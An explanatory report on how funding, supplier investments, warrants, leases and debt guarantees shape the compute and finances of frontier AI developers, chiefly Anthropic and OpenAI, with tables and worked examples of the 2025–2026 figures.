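# How funding and compute supplied to frontier AI developers affect research speed, risk-taking and market position

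## What frontier developers spend money on and where it comes from

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else, while Google and Meta build frontier models inside much larger businesses. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, which the developer's computers adjust by processing enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Once the model works well enough, businesses and individuals pay to use it, often to write software or handle office work. Although the product is software, a developer needs a huge physical plant and owes most of the money for it whether or not customers turn up.

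### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the processing capacity that a developer uses to train, study and run its models. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and rival designs from Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, install these chips in data centres by the tens of thousands. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and accountants measure it in dollars. Data-centre planners measure it in gigawatts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run.

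Developers use compute for training, research experiments and serving. Training produces the model. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, and the developer has nothing to sell from it until it ends. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test a new design, data mix or training method before the developer commits a large run to it. They also include tests of what a finished model can do and how safely it behaves. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. It grows with demand and is the only use that earns money directly.

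Largely the same chips can do all of this work. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. The outlet estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. When capacity is short, serving customers leaves less compute for research.

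### Why the money goes out first

A developer has to commit most of this money before it earns any, partly because it cannot sell a model before building it. The companies that supply the land, power connections, buildings and chips for data centres also often borrow to do so, and therefore have reason to want a customer who has already promised to pay. Anthropic bought the computing capacity behind its 2026 sales 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Several of its largest contracts oblige it to pay a minimum however little it uses.

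Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and about a quarter of it comes from five customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company is committed to its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

Buying compute in advance can raise or lower a developer's profit. Anthropic took in $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand surged while the capacity it had already bought stayed roughly fixed. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, after more capacity arrived, revenue rose 47 percent to $16.96 billion, but the company incurred an additional $5 billion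 of computing costs. Its operating result (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of investments or debts) went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Ordering too little compute can also reduce profit. Anthropic fills gaps with short-term rentals, which usually cost more per unit, and it still had more demand than it could serve.

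### The channels of funding

Because revenue comes late, developers need outside money. The simplest way to raise it is to sell shares, which are portions of ownership. The company never has to repay shareholders, but its earlier owners then hold a smaller part of it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion from private investors, partly to expand compute. In November it held an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public.

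Some chip makers and cloud companies invest in the developers that buy from them, an arrangement called supplier investment. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). Cloud companies can also give support in kind through cloud credits, which developers can spend only on computing time from the company that granted them.

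A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on terms set when the company was worth less, while keeping a claim to repayment if the borrower does badly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) traced $8.0 billion of convertible notes that Amazon bought from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary debt can't be turned into shares, and the borrower repays it with interest. Under a lease, the developer pays rent to use chips or buildings that somebody else owns. Suppliers sometimes also lend the developer money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, provides the credit behind $42 billion of notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent, at 9 percent interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash.

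Public money covers grants, tax relief, cheap loans, guarantees and access to publicly owned computers. When a government buys access to a model, its payments count as revenue. Developers can receive revenue or grants without taking on a new owner or creditor.

### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company offers its shares to the public. No other company devoted mainly to frontier AI had disclosed its finances in this way.

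By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and held $131.7 billion, of which $112.4 billion was cash and $19.3 billion was short-term investments. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), only two companies outside banking held more, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The research firm SemiAnalysis subtracted Anthropic's holdings from the total it had raised and concluded that the company had used up only $9.4 billion since its founding, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter thezvi.

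The subtraction is correct, but it supports only limited conclusions. It gives spending net of everything customers had paid. Gross spending was several times larger, with compute alone costing $7.3 billion in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the following six months. The May share sale, which brought in nearly half of all the money raised, was also only a month old, and a company that rents chips on credit can add a lot of capacity before its cash falls. The large reserve does show that in mid-2026 Anthropic had plenty of money but too little compute. Cash can secure a place in the queue for chips and power, but the capacity arrives a year or more later.

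Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It made an operating loss of $693 million, so its other costs came to roughly $8 billion, including pay, marketing and the commissions that cloud companies take when they resell Claude. Compute is a frontier developer's largest expense, but it made up only a little more than half of Anthropic's total costs in this half-year.

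The loss that made headlines was far larger, at $80.7 billion, and most of it came from the convertible notes. For example, if a developer borrows $100 million on a note that the lender can exchange for one million shares, and the share price then rises from $100 to $500, the lender's claim becomes worth $500 million. Under the accounting treatment that Anthropic uses, the developer must show the claim at its new value and record the extra $400 million as a loss, although no cash has left the company. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, but the earlier shareholders bear a real cost because they now own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

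Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026, and the change in value of its notes and similar instruments came to $72.4 billion, about nine-tenths of the net loss. By subtraction, around $7.7 billion came from other non-operating items. Charges of the same kind had already grown from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion the next year and $34.3 billion the year after, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). By June 2026 Anthropic had accumulated losses of $132.9 billion. Without these revaluations the figure would be about $19.7 billion, which is a better measure of how far its costs have exceeded its income.

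Anthropic's cash reserve barely changed over the summer. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). The IPO then raised about $91.6 billion before fees, and seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares alongside it, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Excluding the borrowing, these sums total nearly $250 billion. Anthropic also had commitments of about $900.9 billion, almost all for compute, of which $70.7 billion was due within a year.

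### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statements for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and its net loss reached $60.4 billion. Here too the two losses differ, by about $39.5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that most of the difference comes from revaluing instruments that can convert into shares. If so, OpenAI's net loss, like Anthropic's, is a poor measure of its cash use, and the operating loss is the figure to compare.

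| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating loss per dollar of revenue | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 | Audited; known through the press |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 | Annual accounts in a public filing |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.04 | Interim accounts in a public filing |
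| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.03 | Interim accounts in a public filing |

In 2025, the only year for which both companies' accounts are available, Anthropic lost slightly more than OpenAI per dollar of revenue. Comparing Anthropic's 2026 results with OpenAI's 2025 results would make Anthropic look misleadingly strong, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The two companies' results may have diverged since 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic made a small second-quarter profit, but OpenAI has made no public filing that could confirm this. Their revenue figures may also not be comparable. A developer that sells through a cloud marketplace can record the customer's whole payment as revenue and the marketplace's commission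 as an expense, as Anthropic appears to do, or it can record only the part it receives.

OpenAI's accounts also show that some of its investors are suppliers or customers too. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and sells it computing capacity. About 9 percent of its revenue came from two investors, the Japanese group SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million).

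No regulator has endorsed these figures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks whether a prospectus discloses what the law requires but does not vouch for the accuracy of its figures, as the cover page of Anthropic's prospectus states. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of part-year accounts, so Anthropic's 2026 figures may have been checked less thoroughly than its 2025 ones. An auditor examined OpenAI's 2025 accounts, but OpenAI has not published them, so outsiders depend on what journalists chose to report. OpenAI has submitted its prospectus only in confidence and does not plan to list before 2027 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*).

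Run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, deserve the most caution. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026, while its revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion. The $71 billion is a projection that holds only if customers who can leave at any time keep buying at the September pace.

Money and compute on this scale could speed up frontier developers' research, although a developer may spend extra compute on customers instead, and doubling compute may not double progress. They could also change how much risk a developer takes. Large cash reserves make it easier to hold back an unsafe model, while fixed bills for chips give a reason to release it. Finally, they could settle market position by determining which companies can afford to stay at the frontier and how much of those companies their suppliers come to own.

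## Chip makers and cloud companies that invest in their own customers

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers that use their chips or data centres. The chip maker AMD has promised its own shares to customers that buy enough of its products. Supplier financing means investment, credit or guarantees that a seller gives its own customer. When the customer spends the money on the seller's products, the arrangement is circular, and the same dollars count first as an investment and then as revenue. Critics suspect such deals make demand for AI computing look larger than it is.

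### A circular deal step by step

Suppose that a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At that margin, the chips cost the maker $2.52 billion to produce, and the two companies' accounts change as follows.

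| Step | Chip maker's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The maker buys $10 billion of new shares in the developer | Cash falls by $10 billion and investments rise by $10 billion; no revenue | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $10 billion; no revenue |
| The developer buys $10 billion of chips | Cash and revenue rise by $10 billion; after $2.52 billion of production costs, gross profit is $7.48 billion | Cash falls by $10 billion and equipment rises by $10 billion |
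| The developer uses the chips for several years | The stake gains or loses value with the developer | The cost of the chips becomes an expense, a part each year |

After the second step, the maker has its $10 billion back and owns a stake for which it nominally paid $10 billion. It has given up chips that cost $2.52 billion to make and owes tax on the profit. At the 17 percent tax rate that NVIDIA (2025) forecast for itself, the tax would be about $1.3 billion, bringing the maker's cost for the stake to about $3.8 billion. The developer has the chips and as much cash as before, but its earlier owners now hold a smaller part of it. In effect, it has paid for the chips with shares. The maker could have helped the developer with a price cut instead, but unlike the investment, that would have lowered the maker's reported revenue and margin.

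The stake is this cheap only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, the maker gave up that money and bought its stake at full price. Nvidia reported in November 2025 that its cloud computing chips were sold out, and a year later it could still sell every AI chip it made, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. The $2.52 billion figure therefore understates what an investment costs Nvidia and is more accurate for a supplier with spare chips.

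If the sale depends on the investment, the price the maker pays for its stake is poor evidence of the developer's value. The maker breaks even before tax if the stake is worth $2.52 billion, so it can afford a price that an outside investor would refuse.

If demand fails and the developer closes, the maker writes off its $10 billion stake. It had earlier recorded a gross profit of $7.48 billion on the chips, so its net loss on the deal is the $2.52 billion they cost to make. The profit and the loss may fall in different years, and the write-off is recorded as an investment loss, so the revenue reported earlier doesn't change. People who bought the maker's shares because its sales were growing can lose much more. The developer's other shareholders lose their stakes, and its lenders recover what the used chips sell for. If the developer rented its chips from a cloud company, that company loses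 a customer and still has to pay for the chips.

### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a non-binding letter of intent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use. An even split would have meant $10 billion per gigawatt. Under the announced plan, the money was to go to data centres and power supply, which would have freed OpenAI's other funds for chips.

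Nvidia listed its partnership with OpenAI among the highlights of its quarterly results on 19 November 2025. Two weeks later its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies had still not completed a final agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026).

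Later that month a smaller deal replaced it. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's next funding round. Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI*, reported that the round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so $30 billion would buy less than 4 percent of the company. Both reports came out before the deal closed, so the amount Nvidia eventually paid may differ.

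The investment also became less closely tied to chip purchases. Under the September plan, OpenAI would have received money only as it installed Nvidia's systems. The later investment had no such milestones, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the company would remain a "gigantic customer". Treating the $100 billion as already promised in September 2025 overstated OpenAI's funding from Nvidia by at least $70 billion.

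### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD offered OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file after major events, OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030. OpenAI earns this right in parts, called tranches, as it buys chips. It earns the first tranche after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips. To earn the right to all 160 million shares, OpenAI must buy six gigawatts of chips, and the final tranche also requires AMD's share price to reach $600. OpenAI has committed to buying only the first gigawatt.

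Under this arrangement, the customer comes to own part of the supplier. OpenAI can sell the shares and put the proceeds towards its chip bill, so the warrant works as a rebate. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes.

AMD redacted the vesting schedule in its filing, so any calculation of the rebate has to assume one. If the shares vest evenly, OpenAI earns about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt (160 million ÷ 6). The rebate per gigawatt is that number multiplied by one cent less than the share price.

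| AMD share price | Rebate per gigawatt | Value of all 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (illustrative) | $5.3 billion | $32 billion |
| $483.90 (3 November 2026) | $12.9 billion | $77.4 billion |
| $600 (target for the final tranche) | $16.0 billion | $96 billion |

The November price comes from Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026). At that price, OpenAI could not have claimed the final tranche no matter how many chips it had bought, so the shares' $77.4 billion value is more than OpenAI could have collected that day.

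AMD's later deal with Meta shows how large such a rebate can become. In February 2026 AMD agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion of chips over five years and gave it a warrant for as much as 10 percent of AMD, Business Standard reports. AMD's third-quarter accounts include a charge of $1.07 billion for the two warrants, or 66 cents a share, which implies about 1.6 billion shares. A tenth of them would have been worth about $78 billion in early November, more than the maximum value of the chip sales. Meta may never earn the full amount, but such a warrant is worth more as AMD's share price rises, and the expected sales to Meta and OpenAI are one reason for the price to rise.

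AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost of the warrant, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. They have some protection if demand fails, since OpenAI's right to any shares it has not earned lapses. OpenAI has less protection, because the warrant loses value when AI shares fall, which is also when OpenAI would find it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

Smaller suppliers have copied the method. The chip start-up Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment. Marvell gave Google the right to buy a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants as part of a $60 billion chip deal. Nvidia had more orders than chips, so it had less need to offer its customers a discount.

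### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic also planned to run its models on Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity. Nvidia's money could therefore pass through Anthropic to Microsoft and return to Nvidia when Microsoft bought chips. Even if both investors paid in full, Anthropic would need another $15 billion from customers, lenders or other shareholders to meet its Azure commitment.

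Amazon and Google have invested more and for longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* lists how much each had invested by October 2026, how much more it had promised, and the minimum Anthropic must spend with it.

| Supplier | Invested | Further promises | Anthropic's minimum spending | Investment and promises as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
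| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | $110 billion through 2036 | 30 percent |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion, tied to performance targets | $114.5 billion through 2033 | 38 percent |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | None reported | $44.9 billion | 11 percent |

All three suppliers are due to receive far more than they have put in. But some of the money Amazon has promised is closely linked to its own sales. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility (a standing offer to lend) that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic.

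Amazon has made an enormous profit on its early investment in Anthropic. It still holds about $6.2 billion of convertible notes that it can exchange for 1.84 billion shares, or $3.37 a share. At the IPO price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation, almost 25 times the face value of the notes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi counts such notes as shares already, which is reasonable, but Amazon is also a creditor until it converts them.

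Amazon can report gains on its stake in Anthropic without selling any of it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from marking up its holdings after Anthropic's latest funding round. The same rise in valuation produced much of Anthropic's own net loss. Neither Amazon's gain nor Anthropic's loss measures how much computing anyone bought or sold.

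Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the IPO, and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares. Neither company's shares carry voting rights.

More suppliers agreed to invest through the $26 billion private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers, alongside the IPO. Google and Nvidia each agreed to invest $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). TSMC, which manufactures chips for many of the others, agreed to invest $0.5 billion. AMD had already committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in September, according to Holloway's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus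 Timing Blurs After AMD's $5bn Bet* (2026).

Google had already promised $20 billion and had an option to invest up to $10 billion of that alongside the IPO. If its purchase used that option, the $26 billion placement added at most $16 billion to what suppliers had agreed to provide.

The placement gives a better idea of Anthropic's value than a private deal with one supplier would, because all seven companies paid the same $83 as the public. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that orders for the public shares came to nearly seven times the number available. That multiple exaggerates demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they want. The suppliers' commitments may also have encouraged other buyers. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* notes that advance commitments help a company show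 demand before it sells to the wider market. Still, outside investors with no chips to sell bought $81.3 billion of shares at the same $83 price.

### Whether the deals inflate demand

Critics most often compare these investments to the telecommunications boom around 2000. Makers of network equipment such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy their equipment. The makers recorded the sales promptly, although many of the buyers had few subscribers and heavy debts. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one buyer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. When investors stopped funding such companies, the equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and new orders, and Lucent's annual sales fell by more than half in two years.

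AI suppliers have similar reasons to keep their customers buying. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calls Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google "increasingly circular". Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that these ties have drawn attention from competition authorities. When a supplier's sales rise, investors can't easily tell how much of the increase came from money the supplier put into its customers.

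Lucent lent to its customers, which had to repay on fixed dates whether or not they had subscribers. Most of the money described here, by contrast, buys shares, and a developer that does badly owes its shareholders nothing. A fall in demand would reduce the value of suppliers' stakes but would not by itself push a developer into default. The telecom comparison fits supplier credit better, such as the $42 billion of notes behind Anthropic's chip rent or Nvidia's guarantees for data centres.

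Defenders of the deals reply that demand is real and that the investments are small beside the suppliers' sales. Nvidia's figures mostly support them. Its quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion in October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. If Nvidia paid OpenAI the full $30 billion during that year, along with the full $10 billion it had promised Anthropic in November 2025, and every dollar came back as chip orders, the investments would have added an average of $10 billion a quarter. That equals 9 percent of the latest quarter's revenue and about a sixth of the increase. The true amount was probably lower, because the developers also had to pay for salaries, buildings and other suppliers.

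This calculation counts only Nvidia's own money. An investment by Nvidia may also reassure lenders and other shareholders, whose money is then spent on chips too, but the size of that effect is unknown. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, up 71 percent in a year. Those companies have big profits from other businesses, but they buy chips partly because developers have signed contracts with them. Anthropic alone must spend at least $269.4 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia's sales to smaller AI clouds and to industrial and business customers grew faster over the same year, by 195 percent to $47.5 billion.

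These deals can be large for a supplier. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta up to about a tenth of the company each. Technology analyst Bob O'Donnell told Reuters that incentives had contributed to some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more. AMD's results don't show how much each contributed, because OpenAI and Meta receive the chips and the incentive together.

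When chips are so scarce that a supplier can sell everything it makes, investing in a customer changes who gets the chips and may raise their price, but it cannot increase the number sold until production grows. Anthropic reports that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. A shortage doesn't prove that demand will last, though, because buyers spending investors' money can also cause one.

The developers' own accounts are a better test, because they show whether customers pay enough to cover the computing. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 fell short of its compute bill, so investors paid for at least a third of that bill. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill, enough to cover most of its other costs too. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its total costs in 2025, the latest year with known accounts. The charge that investors' money props up demand for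 computing was therefore accurate for both companies in 2025, but no longer for Anthropic by mid-2026.

Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's suppliers, made up 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. In most of these sales, the cloud companies resell Claude for a commission, which Reuters estimated at about 16 cents per dollar at Amazon and Google in 2025. The businesses that use Claude pay for it, so these sales count as outside demand. The exception is whatever the cloud companies buy for their own use, which is circular revenue because the money comes from Anthropic's suppliers.

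The same accounts contain much less information about the years ahead. Anthropic's cash reserve could cover the $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year, even without further growth. To pay the other $830 billion, the company needs customers it does not yet have or investors willing to wait for them. The suppliers' $26 billion is only 3 percent of the total commitments, too little to make up for the lost revenue if those customers do not appear.

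Suppliers also risk losses on their own orders if the same forecast is wrong. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory chips. If orders from developers and cloud companies slumped, Nvidia would be left with parts it had promised to buy and could not use, and it could lose far more on those contracts than on its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

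## Long-term compute contracts, leases and debt

Suppliers' investments cover only a small part of the cost of the data centres developers expect to use. Builders borrow much of the rest from lenders, who agree because a developer has promised years of payments. The promise is usually a take-or-pay contract, under which the developer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that debt could supply more than half of the outside money data centres need between 2026 and 2028.

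### How a contract becomes a loan

A typical arrangement has four steps.

1. The developer signs a lease or a take-or-pay contract for capacity that does not exist yet.
2. A cloud company or builder sets up a special-purpose company, a separate business that owns the project and owes its debts.
3. Banks and investment funds lend to the special-purpose company. The developer's payments cover the interest and repayments, and the chips or buildings serve as collateral, which lenders can seize and sell if the payments stop.
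4. If lenders doubt that the developer can pay for so long, a stronger firm adds a backstop, a promise to pay if the developer cannot.

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, borrow in much the same way. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has borrowed billions of dollars, using its chips and customer contracts as collateral.

A special-purpose company limits its parent's losses because lenders can normally claim only the project's assets. Its debts may also stay off the parent's balance sheet, making it hard for outsiders to tell how much the parent could still lose through leases and guarantees.

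Chips are awkward collateral because nobody knows how fast they will lose value. Suppose lenders provide a $10 billion loan against chips worth $10 billion, and the borrower repays $2 billion a year for five years. After two years it owes $6 billion. If the chips lose a fifth of their original price each year, they are worth $6 billion and cover the debt. If they lose a third of their remaining value each year, they are worth $4.4 billion, and the lenders lose $1.6 billion if the borrower defaults. If the repayments were spread over ten years instead, the borrower would still owe $8 billion and the lenders would lose $3.6 billion.

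The Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long AI chips stay useful. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but faster new designs could shorten their useful lives. Most AI debt so far has run for more than ten years and paid for buildings, which last longer than chips. However, a building also loses value if it can't support the latest chips. Borrowing against chips will probably grow, since JP Morgan estimates that chips may require over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years.

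Developers need backstops because their credit is weaker than their suppliers'. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Most hyperscalers are rated AA- or higher, near the top of the scale. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little debt rated below investment grade. Anthropic's large cash reserve only partly reassures a lender, because the company could spend it long before a 20-year lease ends.

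### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio lease

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 percent on the morning of the reports, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, and the price of insurance against a default on its bonds jumped. The companies then reduced the guarantee, and in August Nvidia agreed to provide up to $105 billion.

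Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. The original plan covered 10 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt. The final guarantee covers a first phase of about 5 gigawatts at $21 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia has an option to extend it to the whole campus. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* gives these figures. Other reports give 4.25 gigawatts for the first phase and 8 for the full site, probably because they leave out the power for cooling and other non-computing equipment.

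OpenAI has leased the site for 20 years from SB Energy, a builder that SoftBank controls. SB Energy must raise the money for construction, and Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in it. When the companies announced the deal, they had not decided how to split the construction financing between equity and debt, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). The lease and the guarantee came before the financing, so SB Energy can show both to lenders. SB Energy expects the first 800 megawatts to come online in 2028.

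If OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent. If it finds none, it tries to sell the site, and Nvidia pays any shortfall between the sale price and an agreed minimum value. For example, if the minimum for the finished part of the site is $40 billion and a buyer pays $25 billion, Nvidia pays $15 billion, and lenders who are owed $40 billion or less recover everything. Nvidia's guarantee does not cover unfinished buildings, so lenders still bear the risk that construction stalls.

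Accounts differ on whether Nvidia has also guaranteed some of the rent. People familiar with the deal told the *Wall Street Journal* that Nvidia backs only the value of the site, but Nvidia said publicly that the guarantee also covers part of the lease and power payments. Nvidia's statement deserves more weight than the anonymous accounts. It also implies a larger risk, because Nvidia could owe money during a default even before anyone sells the site.

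In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said the site could bring in up to $200 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75 percent, that would mean $150 billion of gross profit, more than the guarantee could cost. But if Nvidia had to pay, it would probably be during a slump in AI, when its chip sales would be falling and few buyers would want a data centre. Nvidia has also discussed financing OpenAI's purchases of the chips. If it does, an OpenAI default would leave it with unpaid loans as well as a bill for the buildings.

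### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic has a similar arrangement that covers the chips themselves. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by *Fortune*, describes a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should begin in 2027.

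If Anthropic misses its lease payments and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays any shortfall below that level, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $50 billion is outstanding when Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall below $36.25 billion.

| Sale price of the equipment | Broadcom pays | Financiers lose |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
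| $30 billion | $6.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| $10 billion | $26.25 billion | $13.75 billion |

The financiers bear losses up to 27.5 percent of the outstanding amount, or $13.75 billion in this case, and Broadcom bears anything beyond that. This gives the financiers a reason to check whether Anthropic can pay, which they would not have if Broadcom had guaranteed the whole debt. A severe fall in chip prices would hurt Broadcom most. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA warned that Google's TPUs, the chips that Broadcom makes, are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them.

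The interest rate on Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for Anthropic's chip rent rises from 9 percent to 13 percent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. Over five years, $1 billion of unpaid notes grows to $1.54 billion at 9 percent and $1.84 billion at 13 percent. After a miss, the notes can also convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, so each dollar of debt buys about $1.18 of shares. Converting at this discount leaves Anthropic's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company than converting at the market price would.

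### How Anthropic's commitments reached $900.9 billion

Anthropic's published total commitments rose more than sixteenfold in less than a year, partly because it signed new contracts and partly because later totals included more types of commitment.

| Date and source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the end of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Non-cancellable commitments only |
| Confidential prospectus, reported on 29 September 2026 | At least $518 billion over a decade | Expected infrastructure spending, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
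| Public prospectus, 26 October | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
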